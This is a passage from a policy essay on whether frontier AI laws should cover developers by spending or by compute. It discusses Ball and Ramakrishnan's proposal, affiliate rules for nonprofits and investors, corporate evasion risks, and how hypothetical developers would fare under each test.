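Spending is a better measure than revenue for a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect lawmakers to have to update a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

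A company might try to split its spending between several organisations. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look past such structures in company, bankruptcy, labour and banking law. They add that so few developers work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

Ball's draft adds together the spending of all affiliates, including organisations where one controls the other. One organisation controls another if it has at least 25% of the voting interests, can appoint most of the board or has a controlling influence in some other way. C and its nonprofit would be affiliates because C chooses the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's company would be affiliates for the same reason, even if the Foundation sold its shares. Microsoft might be an affiliate of OpenAI, depending on the voting rights that come with its 27% stake.

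C could make its position less clear by letting friendly outsiders choose the board. A court would then have to decide whether C's donations gave it a controlling influence. If C paid the nonprofit to do research for it, the draft would count the payments as C's own spending on "contracted services", but it might not count a gift.

For clearer cases, New York's 2025 bill directed courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated organisations jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, and if that structure would otherwise frustrate recovery of a penalty. That would help the state collect a fine from C, but it wouldn't settle whether the nonprofit had any duties to begin with.

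The main weakness of a spending test is that it misses A and B, even if their models are dangerous. At the rental rate used earlier, $1 billion would buy about 5.6 × 10^26 operations, more than five times the states' threshold. Donated computing would probably count as spending under Ball's draft, because the draft relies on US accounting rules, which generally require nonprofits to record donated resources they use as an expense. Even with donated computing counted, B could train two models at $360 million each within 36 months and stay below $1 billion. A third would bring the total to $1.08 billion.

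A spending test can also burden a company that spends heavily on many models, none of them dangerous. Ball's draft reduces this problem by letting the company leave out of its framework any model that can't pose a material catastrophic risk, as long as it explains why.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest that a law could combine compute and spending. If it covered developers that passed either 10^26 operations or $1 billion, A, B and C's nonprofit would all have duties. If it required both, only C's nonprofit would have duties, through its affiliation with C. Requiring both would exempt B even if its model were dangerous. Requiring either would burden B even if its model were harmless, though a legislature could reduce that problem by letting B show that its model is weaker than those people can already download.
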